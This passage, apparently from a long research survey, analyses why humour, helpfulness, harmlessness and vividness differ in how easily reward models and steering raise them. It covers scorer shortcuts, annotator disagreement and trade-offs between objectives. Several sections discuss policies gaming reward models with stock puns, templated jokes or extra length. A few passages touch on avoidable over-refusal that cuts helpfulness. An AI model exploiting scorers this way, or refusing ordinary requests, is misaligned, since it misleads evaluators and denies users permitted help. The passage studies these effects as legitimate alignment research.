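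| GRM-llama-3B | **3.79** | **3.99** |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore also compare the reply with a reference, but training on either made the policy worse than its starting model, so a reference is not enough by itself. PrefBERT did about as well as GRM-llama-3B with roughly a twentieth of the parameters.

Li, Chang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gave the policies trained with GRM-llama-3B extra credit for length, so the near tie may overstate how well that reward model works. The larger GRM-trained policy received a higher average grade than the PrefBERT-trained one on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations (4.29 to 4.09), but slightly lower average grades on the other two datasets.

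Their GPT-4 judge has two features that people hope will prevent shortcuts. It reasons about each reply before grading it, and it is instructed to consider factuality, relevance, clarity and organisation, conciseness, and completeness. If the suspicion about length is right, neither the reasoning nor the instruction to consider conciseness was enough to prevent this one.

A more detailed rubric could help by including criteria that a template would fail. For the joke about a boss, it might require that the punchline depend on something earlier in the reply, and that the joke no longer work if the request had been about a dentist. The second criterion targets the template, since banter about the decades would work with almost any subject. But a rubric that is the same for every prompt could still create new shortcuts. If it awards a point for wordplay, a policy can add a stock pun to every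 reply.

A reference answer suits factual questions better than jokes. Two good jokes about a boss may have nothing else in common, so a scorer that compares a reply with one reference joke could penalise a reply that is better than the reference. Scoring humour probably requires either a judge that can recognise many kinds of joke or direct comparisons by people.

### Changing the scorer

If this explanation is right, replacing the scorers should change which qualities look easy to improve. The gains could rank differently when a different scorer rates the same replies, or a policy trained with that scorer could learn to write different replies.

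The existing results show some of each. In the PAD experiments, the small harmlessness model and ArmoRM gave opposite results on whether steering had made the same replies more harmless.

In Li, Chang and colleagues' experiment, changing only the reward raised the smaller model's final grade from 2.47 to 3.79. The untrained model scored 3.21. But this is one overall grade, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the reward would reverse the relative positions of humour and helpfulness.

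The scorer can't be the whole explanation either, because PAD and MetaAligner raised different qualities under the same three reward models. Steering vectors also work much better for some writing traits than for others, even though no policy is learning to exploit a reward model. A judge chooses the example replies for each vector, though, so its preferences could still influence the results.

Vividness is a useful test of the prediction because none of the three standard scorers covers it. If a scorer counted similes and sensory adjectives, vividness should be about as easy as humour, since a policy could add "like a ghost" or "golden light" to almost anything. It should be much harder if the scorer required details specific to the scene.

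To test this explanation directly, researchers could train the same starting model for humour, helpfulness and vividness with two sets of scorers, one that accepts stock features and one that penalises anything that fits every prompt. They would then compare the standardised gain in each quality at the same KL. If the explanation is right, the stricter scorers should reduce the gains in humour and vividness more than the gain in helpfulness. If the order of the three gains stayed the same across several such changes of scorer, the explanation would be wrong.

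Another check needs no training. Researchers could take a policy's highest-scoring replies, attach each to an unrelated prompt, and score them again with a reward model that reads the prompt. A reply about yogurt should lose most of its helpfulness score when the question is about car insurance. If a reply keeps its humour score after the swap, the reward model is probably rewarding a style that would work with any prompt.

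## Third explanation: how far people agree

People often disagree about which of two jokes is funnier. If they disagree enough, even a perfectly trained reward model will give the two jokes almost the same score, and the scores will do little to steer generation toward either one.

The best argument for this explanation is that preference weights can't account for differences in taste. Two users can ask for different amounts of humour, but the same reward model scores it for both. If one likes puns and the other sarcasm, a reward model trained on both people's choices learns an average of their tastes, which may suit neither. Harmlessness seems different, since nearly everyone would want a model to refuse to help build a bomb. Vividness should be like humour, because a description that one reader finds vivid will seem overwritten to another. On this view, a funnier starting model or a stricter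 scorer wouldn't help much, because there is no single ranking of jokes to learn.

### What disagreement does to the reward

Suppose a share p of people prefer joke A to joke B. The Bradley–Terry model matches their choices when

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 90% prefer A, the reward gap is ln 9, or 2.20. If 60% prefer A, it is ln 1.5, or 0.41, which is less than a fifth as large.

Suppose the starting model writes the two jokes equally often. Making it always write A takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever p is. The table shows the resulting win rate against the starting model, counting identical jokes as half a win.

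| Share preferring A | Reward gap | Gain in average reward | Win rate | Lowest possible training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 70% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 62.5% | 0.56 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

The first three gains all equal one standard deviation of the starting model's scores, yet the win rate falls from 70% to 55%. Dividing each gain by that standard deviation would therefore hide the effect.

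Disagreement also makes the reward model harder to train. If 90% of people prefer one joke in a pair, a model that learns this perfectly has a loss 0.37 lower than one that scores both jokes the same, but if only 60% prefer it, the loss is just 0.02 lower. Disagreement also makes labels from small panels of annotators less reliable. The majority of three people will pick the more popular joke 97% of the time if 90% of people prefer it, but only 65% of the time if 60% do. Reaching 97% in the second case would take nearly 90 people per pair.

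All this assumes that a given gap in reward always corresponds to the same level of agreement. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper behind HH-RLHF, by comparing score gaps with how often annotators preferred the higher-scoring reply. Their helpfulness model followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely, and a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

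The standard humour classifier, by contrast, wasn't trained on people's choices between jokes, so its score can rise by several points however much people disagree about what is funny. That disagreement therefore can't explain how easily the humour score moved in the steering experiments, though it may limit how much funnier readers find the generated text.

A 60–40 split can also arise in two ways. The jokes may be about equally good, so that each person chooses almost at random, or people may have firm but opposite tastes. For example, if half the audience prefers the pun 90% of the time and the other half prefers the sarcastic joke 90% of the time, the overall split is 50–50 and the reward gap is zero, even though every individual has a strong preference. A separate reward model for each half would have a gap of 2.20.

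Researchers could distinguish the two cases by showing people the same pairs again a few weeks later. People who had chosen almost at random would often contradict themselves, unlike people with firm tastes. Only firm but differing tastes would support the claim that there is no single target. Near-random choices could just mean that the starting model's jokes are too alike for people to care which one they get.

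### Measured agreement

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers who compared the replies decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers judged about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two randomly chosen people would agree that often if, for every pair, about 75% of people preferred the same reply. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward models also did worse on it. The figure covers both qualities together, so we can't tell from it whether people agree more about harmlessness than about helpfulness.

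Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators rate replies from 0 to 4 on five qualities and measured agreement separately for each. They used quadratic weighted Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and which counts large differences between ratings much more than small ones.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
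|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements included clearer guidelines for unusual cases and the removal of annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest. The researchers also collected up to five ratings per reply and kept the three that were closest together. A final filter removed the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. In total, the researchers discarded about half of the annotations. The 0.791 for helpfulness is therefore partly a result of selection, and 0.465 is a better guide to how far people agree without these steps.

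κ can be low even when people see things similarly. Coherence has one of the lowest values partly because nearly every reply was coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. When almost all ratings are high, annotators would often agree by chance, and κ measures only agreement beyond that level.

HelpSteer2 has no ratings for harmlessness, humour or vividness. The evidence on humour comes from other datasets and uses other statistics:

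- Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, had three people compare 90 pairs of jokes written by language models. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, was 0.416 for all three people and between 0.334 and 0.446 for each two.
- *HumorGen* (2026) reports that three people agreed on 31.7% of 60 pairs.
- Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, cite a Fleiss' κ of about 0.49 for a dataset of puns.

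Comparing the 0.416 with HelpSteer2's 0.465 does not show that people agree nearly as well on humour as on helpfulness. The 0.416 is difficult even to convert into a percentage. If the labels were "first joke" and "second joke", in equal numbers, it would mean that two people agreed on 71% of pairs. But Ajayi and Mitra labelled each choice with the name of the winning model, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. With nine models winning equally often, the same α would mean agreement on only 48% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected from random choices. The true figure probably lies between the two. They also chose pairs in which both jokes were funny, so people would probably agree more often on a random sample.

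The *HumorGen* figure can be roughly converted to the same scale as the one for HH-RLHF. If it counts the pairs on which all three people chose the same joke, and they had to choose one, then any two of them agreed about 54% of the time on average, compared with 63% for HH-RLHF. The explanation predicts a difference in this direction. But 60 pairs are too few to rule out that people were choosing at random, which would produce unanimous choices on 25% of pairs on average. The researchers had also selected the pairs.

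### Learning one audience's taste

Tikhonov and Ivanov believe that a joke is funny only to a particular audience. Their system, built for the humour-writing competition SemEval-2026 Task 1, writes about 50 candidate jokes for each request and uses a model of human preferences to choose one. They trained versions of this model on three datasets. One came from votes on Reddit jokes and another from paid assessors recruited through Scale AI. They collected the third themselves on a website called Humor Arena, where visitors made 2,543 comparisons between one-line jokes written by language models.

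The preference model works as follows:

1. A language model describes 7 to 10 differences between the two jokes in each training pair.
2. The researchers group similar descriptions and remove duplicates, which leaves 17 features, such as a clear punchline or subverted expectations.
3. For a new pair, a language model marks which joke shows more of each feature.
4. A regression trained on human choices turns these marks into a prediction of which joke the audience will prefer.

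The table shows how often the prediction was right when the training and test data came from the same audience or from different ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Reddit | Scale AI | Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | **83%** | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | **64%** | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | **77%** |

The Reddit model was right 83% of the time on Reddit jokes but did little better than guessing on the other two datasets. This fits the idea that humour depends on the audience. But the jokes changed along with the audience, and Reddit votes depend on when a joke was posted and how many people saw it. A better test would show the same jokes to different groups. The model trained on Scale AI's assessors also predicted Reddit votes better than it predicted the assessors' own choices, so some datasets are easier to predict than others.

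The figures on the diagonal count against the strongest form of this explanation, that there is nothing to learn about humour, because a model can predict Humor Arena choices 77% of the time. The standard helpfulness and harmlessness reward models are right on about 73% and 74% of their own test pairs, and researchers still treat helpfulness as learnable. The humour figure is slightly inflated by comparison, because Tikhonov and Ivanov left out pairs that visitors had marked as both good or both bad.

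In human evaluation, the system came first in the competition's English and Chinese sections and second in Spanish. This is encouraging, but the jokes came from strong models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), so it isn't clear how much of the success was due to the preference model.

### Cards Against Humanity

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with the funniest card they can find, which is often offensive. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) took 4,947 rounds from an online version, each with one person's choice among ten cards. They gave each round to five language models twice, changing the order of the cards.

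| How the card was chosen | Matches with the human choice |
|---|---|
| At random | 10% |
| By the five language models | 13–18% |
| By how often players had picked the card in other rounds | 19.1% |
| By boosted trees, a statistical model trained on players' choices | 19.8% |

The models agreed with each other 21% to 45% of the time, far more often than they agreed with the players. Shared biases explain part of this agreement. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people, and all five favoured certain positions in the list.

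If disagreement between groups explained the low match rates, one might expect the models to match some groups much better than others. Fettach and colleagues compared players by gender, sexual orientation, race, political views and location, and found no evidence of large differences. But they had demographic data for at most 824 players and warn that they could not have detected fine differences. Equal match rates also don't show that groups have the same taste, because the models could match men's and women's choices 15% of the time each even if men and women preferred entirely different cards. And people whose sense of humour differs may not differ in any way the survey asked about.

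The result is therefore only weak evidence against this explanation. The simple popularity rule gives stronger evidence, because it beats all five models even though it ignores the sentence that the card is supposed to complete. Players must share some tastes that the models miss, so disagreement among players can't be the whole reason for the low match rates.

Disagreement between people could still be most of the reason. If 20% were the best that anyone could do without knowing the player, two people given the same ten cards would pick the same one at most 20% of the time. But a better predictor might reach 40%. The data can't settle this because each round records only one person's choice. Showing a few hundred of the rounds to 20 people each would settle it.

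### Modelling disagreement

One remedy is to predict the spread of opinion instead of a single verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, call their version d-PM. It estimates the probability that people in general would find a text acceptable, starting from the verdicts of a few annotators and revising them with

revised probability ∝ annotators' share × model's estimate / total of the model's estimates over all texts

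The model calculates this for "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and scales the results to sum to one. Suppose two out of three annotators accept a reply, but the model gives it a 50% chance of being acceptable, compared with its average of 80% for all replies. The formula lowers the probability that the reply is acceptable from 67% to 33%, because the model rates it well below a typical reply. The researchers then train the language model to make replies with higher scores more likely.

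Human raters scored d-PM and simpler methods on two tasks, emotional support and writing moral rules for chatbots. They guessed how many people would find each text helpful or agree with it, on a scale from 1 (nobody) to 5 (everyone). For emotional support, d-PM raised the average from 2.693 to 2.783, while training on a simple majority vote reached 2.763. For moral rules, d-PM raised it from 2.428 to 2.555, while training directly on the estimated share of people who would agree reached 2.502. With only 100 texts per method, such small gains over the simpler methods are weak evidence that the Bayesian step helps.

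The goal of d-PM may also be wrong for humour. It favours text that almost everyone accepts, but a good joke may delight some people and not amuse others, so training for broad approval could easily make jokes blander.

The other remedy is to stop averaging and score each reply for a particular user or style. This would restore the large reward gaps in the pun and sarcasm example, but it needs a reward model that can change its ranking when the user changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on this ability. Each test has four replies to the same basic request, written in different styles, and four versions of the request, each with one right reply. For example, one version asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop.

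The best reward model chose the right reply in 70% of pairs. The highest accuracy in choosing among all four replies was 49%, compared with 25% by chance. When the researchers reworded the requests, the model that scored 49% kept the same ranking of the four replies for only 16% of requests. Language models wrote all the requests and replies, and the styles differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, but not in humour or vividness. The requests also describe what the user wants. Someone who likes dry understatement may never mention it, so a reward model would have to infer that preference from past choices.

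Training a reward model on one user's choices avoids that problem but leaves far less data. If the visitors to Humor Arena fell into ten equal groups with different tastes, each group would have only about 250 comparisons.

### Disagreement about harm

People also disagree about harm, which is a serious objection to the explanation. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment where three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Annotators who followed detailed written guidelines on hate speech had a κ of 0.78. Those who got only a short definition had a κ of 0.15, and those asked whether they personally found the posts hateful agreed about as little. The high agreement therefore came from the guidelines, not from a consensus the annotators already had.

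HelpSteer2 shows a milder version of the same effect, since clearer guidelines were among the changes that raised agreement on helpfulness.

Guidelines could raise agreement on humour in the same way. Annotators told to prefer the joke with the more surprising last word would probably agree quite often, but their agreement wouldn't show which joke is funnier. This matters less for harm, because a company or a legislature can decide what a chatbot must refuse, and a model that follows the decision works as intended even if some users would have drawn the line elsewhere. No one has that kind of authority over what is funny. A weaker form of the explanation still holds. Harmlessness may be easier because someone can define the target, even though people don't naturally agree about it.

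However, this weaker form doesn't fit the data behind most steering experiments. The standard harmlessness scorer was trained on HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers used their own ideas of harm. Its accuracy on test pairs is almost the same as the helpfulness scorer's, so there is no sign that the annotators agreed much more about harm than about helpfulness. Differences in human agreement are therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-4 judged that PAD improved harmlessness far more often than helpfulness.

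A better comparison would use the same texts and the same people for both qualities. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, collected such data for 10,000 short texts, each rated for humour and offence by 20 people aged 18 to 70. Offence is only one part of harm, but researchers can use ratings like these to compare disagreement about humour and offence text by text. One of the competition's tasks was to predict which texts would divide people on humour. A reward model that could do this could also flag texts for which its average score concealed disagreement.

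## Fourth explanation: how the qualities compete

A quality that is easy to raise on its own can be hard to raise alongside another. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, for example, adding safety to the training cut the win rate for helpfulness from 68% to 54%.

On this view, how hard it is to raise helpfulness depends on which other quality is being raised with it. Harmlessness makes it hard, because a refusal is about the least helpful reply possible. Accuracy should make it easier, because an accurate answer is usually useful. Competition can't be the full explanation, though, because when Chen and colleagues steered towards one quality at a time, GPT-4 still judged that helpfulness had improved less often than harmlessness. They used no second weight, although the starting model may already have been a compromise between the two qualities.

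Two qualities can compete because no reply could satisfy both, because their reward models score the same replies in opposite ways, or because a single network has to learn both. A trade-off curve can look similar in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

### When no reply satisfies both

If someone asks how to build a bomb, a reply either explains how or doesn't, so it can't be both helpful and harmless. Suppose 20% of prompts are like this. A policy that refuses them and answers everything else is harmless on every prompt and helpful on 80% of them. Its helpfulness is 20 points lower than that of a policy that answers everything, and no training method can raise it without causing harm.

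Now suppose the policy also refuses half of the ordinary prompts. It is then helpful on only 40% of all prompts, and this additional 40-point loss was avoidable. A trade-off curve plots averages over all prompts, so it doesn't separate the avoidable loss from the unavoidable one.

Humour and helpfulness seldom conflict in this way. A joke is out of place when someone's dog has just died, but a recipe can be both complete and funny. When the two compete, the cause is more likely to be the scores or the model.

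### When the scores disagree

To measure how far pairs of reward models disagree, Lee and colleagues checked how often both models put two replies in the same order. The replies came from a model that had not yet been optimised for either quality. Unrelated reward models would agree on the order half the time. The text below the table explains how the last column was calculated.

| Pair of qualities | Same order | Rank correlation | Gain in each when raising both, as a share of raising it alone |
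|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness, BeaverTails | 26% | −0.66 | 41% |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness, HH-RLHF | 26% | −0.65 | 42% |
| Humour and helpfulness, BeaverTails | 36% | −0.43 | 53% |
| Humour and helpfulness, HH-RLHF | 38% | −0.35 | 57% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness, Reddit posts | 44% | −0.19 | 64% |
| Unrelated scores, for comparison | 50% | 0 | 71% |

The calculation uses the square-root rule for the gain at a given KL. Measure both rewards in standard deviations and suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. An ideal optimiser that raises one reward alone gains √(2 · KL) and changes the other by ρ times as much. If it maximises the sum of the two, that sum has a variance of 2(1 + ρ), and each reward gets half of the sum's gain:

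gain in each = √(2 · KL) · √((1 + ρ) / 2)

With a KL budget of two nats, optimising for harmlessness alone could raise it by 2 standard deviations, but helpfulness would fall by 1.3. If the optimiser raises both equally, each gains about 0.8. Even two unrelated qualities would each gain only 71% of what they could alone, because they share the budget. A quality can therefore seem harder to raise alongside another even when their scores don't conflict.

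Some of the measured disagreement may come from the prompts. If the comparisons include replies to different prompts, a refusal to explain bomb-making and a detailed answer about yogurt could easily rank in opposite orders on harmlessness and helpfulness. Those replies are not alternatives to each other, so the correlation would overstate the conflict between the two qualities on any one prompt.

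### Choosing which weightings to practise

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, humour and helpfulness were harder to train together than harmlessness and helpfulness. If negative correlation made a pair hard to train, harmlessness and helpfulness should have been the hardest pair.

The policies were trained on random weightings drawn from three fixed Dirichlet distributions. For two qualities, a Dirichlet distribution has two parameters. When both are large, most draws fall near an even split, and when both are below 1, most draws give nearly all the weight to one quality.

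| Parameters | Draws with one weight above 0.9 | Draws with humour's weight above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), mostly near even | 0.2% | 2% |
| (1, 1), uniform | 20% | 20% |
| (0.5, 0.5), mostly near the extremes | 41% | 30% |

Near-even weightings worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed, so changing the weights hardly changed the scores. Sampling near the extremes recovered much of the front.

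Lee and colleagues attribute this to hard regions among the weightings. At one point they call humour and helpfulness the more conflicting pair, but their own correlations indicate that it is the less conflicting one.

A difference in scale could explain the collapse instead. Suppose a funny reply beats a detailed one by 1 point of humour but loses to it by 4 points of helpfulness. The weighted sum then favours the funny reply only when humour's weight is above 0.8. This happens in 2% of draws under near-even sampling, so the policy learns to write almost only detailed replies. Sampling near the extremes raises the share to 30%. If the two gaps were equal, the threshold would be 0.5, and near-even sampling would favour each kind of reply equally often.

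This is a conjecture, but Lee and colleagues train the policy on raw rewards, so the scales could matter. Rescaling the humour scores before training would test it. If the front then did not collapse under near-even sampling, the original collapse had more to do with the scales than with competition between the qualities.

Their own method, MAESTRO, avoids choosing a distribution in advance. An adversary adjusts the distribution during training so that the policy practises the weightings on which it does worst:

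1. Set both Dirichlet parameters to 1, which makes every weighting equally likely.
2. Draw weightings for eight prompts, generate a reply to each with the current policy, and score the replies on both qualities.
3. Turn the scores into softened ranks within the batch, so that neither scale dominates, and compute each reply's weighted sum R.
4. Compare each R with the batch average b. If replies to humour-heavy weightings did worse than average, raise humour's parameter relative to the other, which makes such weightings more common. If both extremes did badly, lower both parameters, which moves the draws outwards.
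5. Draw weightings for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution and train the policy on them with PPO.
6. Repeat from the second step.

The update in the fourth step, for the parameter α of quality i, is

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η · average of (R − b)(log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ]))

where wᵢ is the weight on that quality, E[log wᵢ] is its expected logarithm under the current distribution, and η is a step size, normally 0.1. Suppose the average equals the value for a single reply with 90% of the weight on humour and an R that is 0.2 below b. The parameters for humour and helpfulness then move from (1, 1) to about (1.02, 0.97).

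A policy can score well on average while doing badly on some weightings, which is the reason for looking at the worst ones. Suppose 10% of weightings are hard. A policy that gains one point on the easy 90% and loses one point on the hard 10% raises its average by 0.8, so training for the average favours it. Lee and colleagues let the adversary choose a distribution over weightings because the single worst weighting could change abruptly from one step to the next.

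On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's lowest weighted sum across all weightings was 0.76 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 1.08 for humour and helpfulness. Bone Soups, which averages the parameters of specialists trained on uneven mixtures of the rewards, came second on this measure with 0.41 and 0.67. MAESTRO also matched or beat separate training runs for each weighting on the plotted fronts, and it took 9 GPU hours, less than half as many as any other method compared.

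These results suggest that some of the apparent conflict in earlier work came from poor training. Better training moved the whole front outwards, but the front still slopes downwards, so a user who wants more of one quality has to give up some of the other.

The summarising task showed little trade-off. With a different scorer for summary quality, MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and even separate runs for each weighting differed only slightly. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the near-independence of the two scorers. The calculation above suggests that independence isn't enough, because two unrelated rewards still compete for the same KL budget. Results clustered at a single point are easier to explain if both scores are already close to their ceilings, or if training can hardly raise either of them. A short front can therefore mean either that the two qualities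 are compatible or that neither can improve much.

### When one network learns both

Competition can also arise inside a reward model that has to judge both qualities. Tanwar and Atanasova compared their reward models trained on only the helpfulness or harmlessness half of HH-RLHF with those trained on both. The 54 models used six base models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2) and three random seeds. On held-out comparisons, the helpfulness models were right 71% of the time on their half, and the harmlessness models 72% on theirs. The jointly trained models were right 67% of the time on both halves together.

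To see what joint training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova define retention. Take all the comparisons that at least one specialist gets right, and count the share that the jointly trained model also gets right. It averages 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests, with a wide spread:

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing offensive requests | 19% | 99% | 87% | 0.87 |
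| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 96% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Hard chat comparisons (AlpacaEval) | 96% | 16% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Adversarial instructions (LLMBar, "neighbor" set) | 23% | 74% | 21% | 0.24 |

Retention is a harsh measure because the two specialists tend to make opposite choices, and this disagreement alone makes one of them right on most comparisons. Judging by the figures, at least one specialist appears to have been right about 90% of the time on the adversarial instructions, far more often than either was alone. Retention is therefore close to the jointly trained model's plain accuracy (see the last two columns).

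On the adversarial test, the jointly trained model behaves like the helpfulness specialist, having lost the harmlessness specialist's tendency to mark down replies that look helpful. Its low figure there therefore also doesn't show that the two aims interfered. Accuracy on refusing dangerous requests is better evidence of conflict, since it fell from 96% to 42% when helpfulness data was added to the training.

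Joint training also pushed scores closer to zero, even where the models still ranked the right reply higher. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that a policy trained on these scores without rescaling would learn more slowly, because the scores vary less.

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the networks. For each specialist, they picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on data for its own quality. The two specialists' sets shared about 50% of their neurons, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

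Some of the extra overlap may have nothing to do with the two aims, because a neuron that is highly active on any chat transcript would appear in both sets. The random comparison doesn't rule this out, but comparing activations on unrelated text would.

In the next experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova deleted neurons by setting their activations to zero. Deleting the harmlessness specialists' top neurons lowered their scores on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly improved their accuracy on helpfulness tests. Deleting the helpfulness specialists' top neurons lowered their scores on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised them on harmlessness tests by about 5. They conclude that each set of neurons promotes its own quality and holds back the other.

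Damage alone could produce much of this pattern. On XSTest, deleting the harmlessness specialists' neurons lowered their accuracy from 99% to 71% where refusing was correct, and raised it from 6% to 33% where answering was correct. Both figures moved towards 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Only the models built on GPT-2 medium went well past 50%, rising from 6% to 71% on the requests they should answer, which is harder to explain as damage.

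In the jointly trained models, deleting the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Deleting the neurons in only one specialist's set lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. The comparison is a little unfair because, with a 50% overlap, the shared group is as large as the other two groups combined.

In the most direct experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the jointly trained model and recorded how its accuracy on each test changed. They counted +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had any effect.

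| Neurons copied | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, same procedure | 0.38 | 0.09 |

If every harmlessness test moved, −0.50 means that the two copies pulled in opposite directions on three quarters of them. That is good evidence that the same neurons carry conflicting information about when to refuse. On helpfulness tests the two copies agreed about as often as they disagreed, so the evidence there for a general conflict inside the network is much weaker.

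### Comparing reward models with each other

If it were hard for one network to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, reward models that excel at one should tend to do worse at the other. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 reward models in *RMB*, including general chat models acting as judges. Their benchmark has over 18,000 pairs of replies to real users' prompts, covering 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harm. Some of the harmlessness pairs compare two safe replies, so the benchmark tests more than refusals.

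Among the top ten reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off. With only ten models, however, a rank correlation must reach about −0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this one falls short.

Looking only at the top of the table can also create a negative correlation between accuracy on helpfulness and accuracy on harmlessness. A model that is poor at judging helpfulness gets into an overall top ten only if it is very good at judging harmlessness. Across all 19 models, the published accuracies on simple pairs have a positive rank correlation of about 0.7, so models that judge one quality well tend to judge the other well too.

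The trade-off shows up mainly in the benchmark's harder test, which requires a reward model to rank one reply above several worse ones. Among the ten models with the best overall scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on this test for helpfulness and last for harmlessness, while Starling-RM-34B ranked last for helpfulness and second for harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues note that chat models acting as judges sometimes give neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety rules. This may be part of the reason for the trade-off, and it doesn't involve shared parameters.

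### Asking for two qualities at once

Most of the evidence so far comes from trained rewards, but competition also appears when a user asks for two qualities in the prompt, with no reward model involved. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data at five levels of humour, from 0 to 4. They then repeated the requests with a level of persuasiveness added, either the same for all five texts or random for each.

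GPT-4.1 compared the five texts two at a time, in both orders, and Labroo and colleagues correlated the resulting ranking with the levels they had requested. A correlation of 1 means the ranking matched the order of the requested levels exactly. The table averages their results over the three writing tasks.

| Quality and model | Asked for alone | Second quality fixed | Second quality random |
|---|---|---|---|
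| Humour, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Humour, Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Humour, Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Persuasiveness, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Persuasiveness, Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Persuasiveness, Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Every model lost some control over both qualities, but Llama's control of humour fell by half while Qwen's barely changed. Most of the loss came from mentioning persuasiveness at all, and varying its level from one text to the next usually made little further difference.

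How much control a model loses also depends on which qualities are paired. When Gemma wrote stories, its control of clarity fell from 0.92 to 0.35 once the prompt also specified politeness, while its control of formality only fell from 1.00 to 0.96 alongside assertiveness. Competition can't explain every failure, though, because some qualities are hard to control even on their own. Llama's control of clarity in arguments was −0.02 when clarity was the only quality requested.

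The experiment lacks a comparison that would show whether the qualities themselves conflict. A second instruction makes the prompt longer and adds another requirement, so asking for British spelling might also reduce control of humour. If it reduced control as much as asking for persuasiveness does, the problem would be following two instructions at once. The correlation also measures only the order of the texts, so the range of humour could become narrow without lowering the correlation.

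Steering vectors should also have weaker effects when combined. If two vectors of equal strength have cosine c between their directions, and the text becomes incoherent once their sum passes a certain length, then the strongest push in each direction is √((1 + c) / 2) of what either vector could give alone. This is the formula for two rewards that share a KL budget, with the cosine in place of the correlation. Two unrelated traits can each reach 71% of the strength they could have alone, and four can each reach 50%. A user who wants rhyme, slang and a screenplay at once would get a weaker version of each, even if none of these traits opposed another.

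### Attempts to resolve the conflict

Some remedies change the training step. Conflict-aware gradient methods, such as RACO, compute a separate parameter update for each quality and adjust the combined update when the two conflict. Suppose a model has two parameters, helpfulness improves fastest in the direction (4, 0), and harmlessness improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1). A small step along their average, (1.5, 0.5), changes helpfulness in proportion to 4 × 1.5 = 6 and harmlessness in proportion to −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, so harmlessness falls without an adjustment.

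The remedy removes the part of each direction that opposes the other. This leaves (2, 2) for helpfulness and (0, 1) for harmlessness, with an average of (1, 1.5). Helpfulness now improves by 4 and harmlessness by 0.5. The policy learns helpfulness more slowly but no longer becomes less harmless as a result.

The subtraction works only while some direction improves both qualities. If the two directions were exactly opposite, such as (4, 0) and (−1, 0), nothing would remain and training would stop. The policy would then have reached a point where no small change raises one quality without lowering the other. Conflict-aware gradients can help a policy reach a good compromise, but they can't improve both qualities further from there.

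Preference vectors keep the qualities apart during training. In the simplest version, developers train one copy of the model per quality and subtract the starting model's parameters from each copy. They then add the differences back in whatever amounts the user wants:

θ = θ₀ + a₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + a₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

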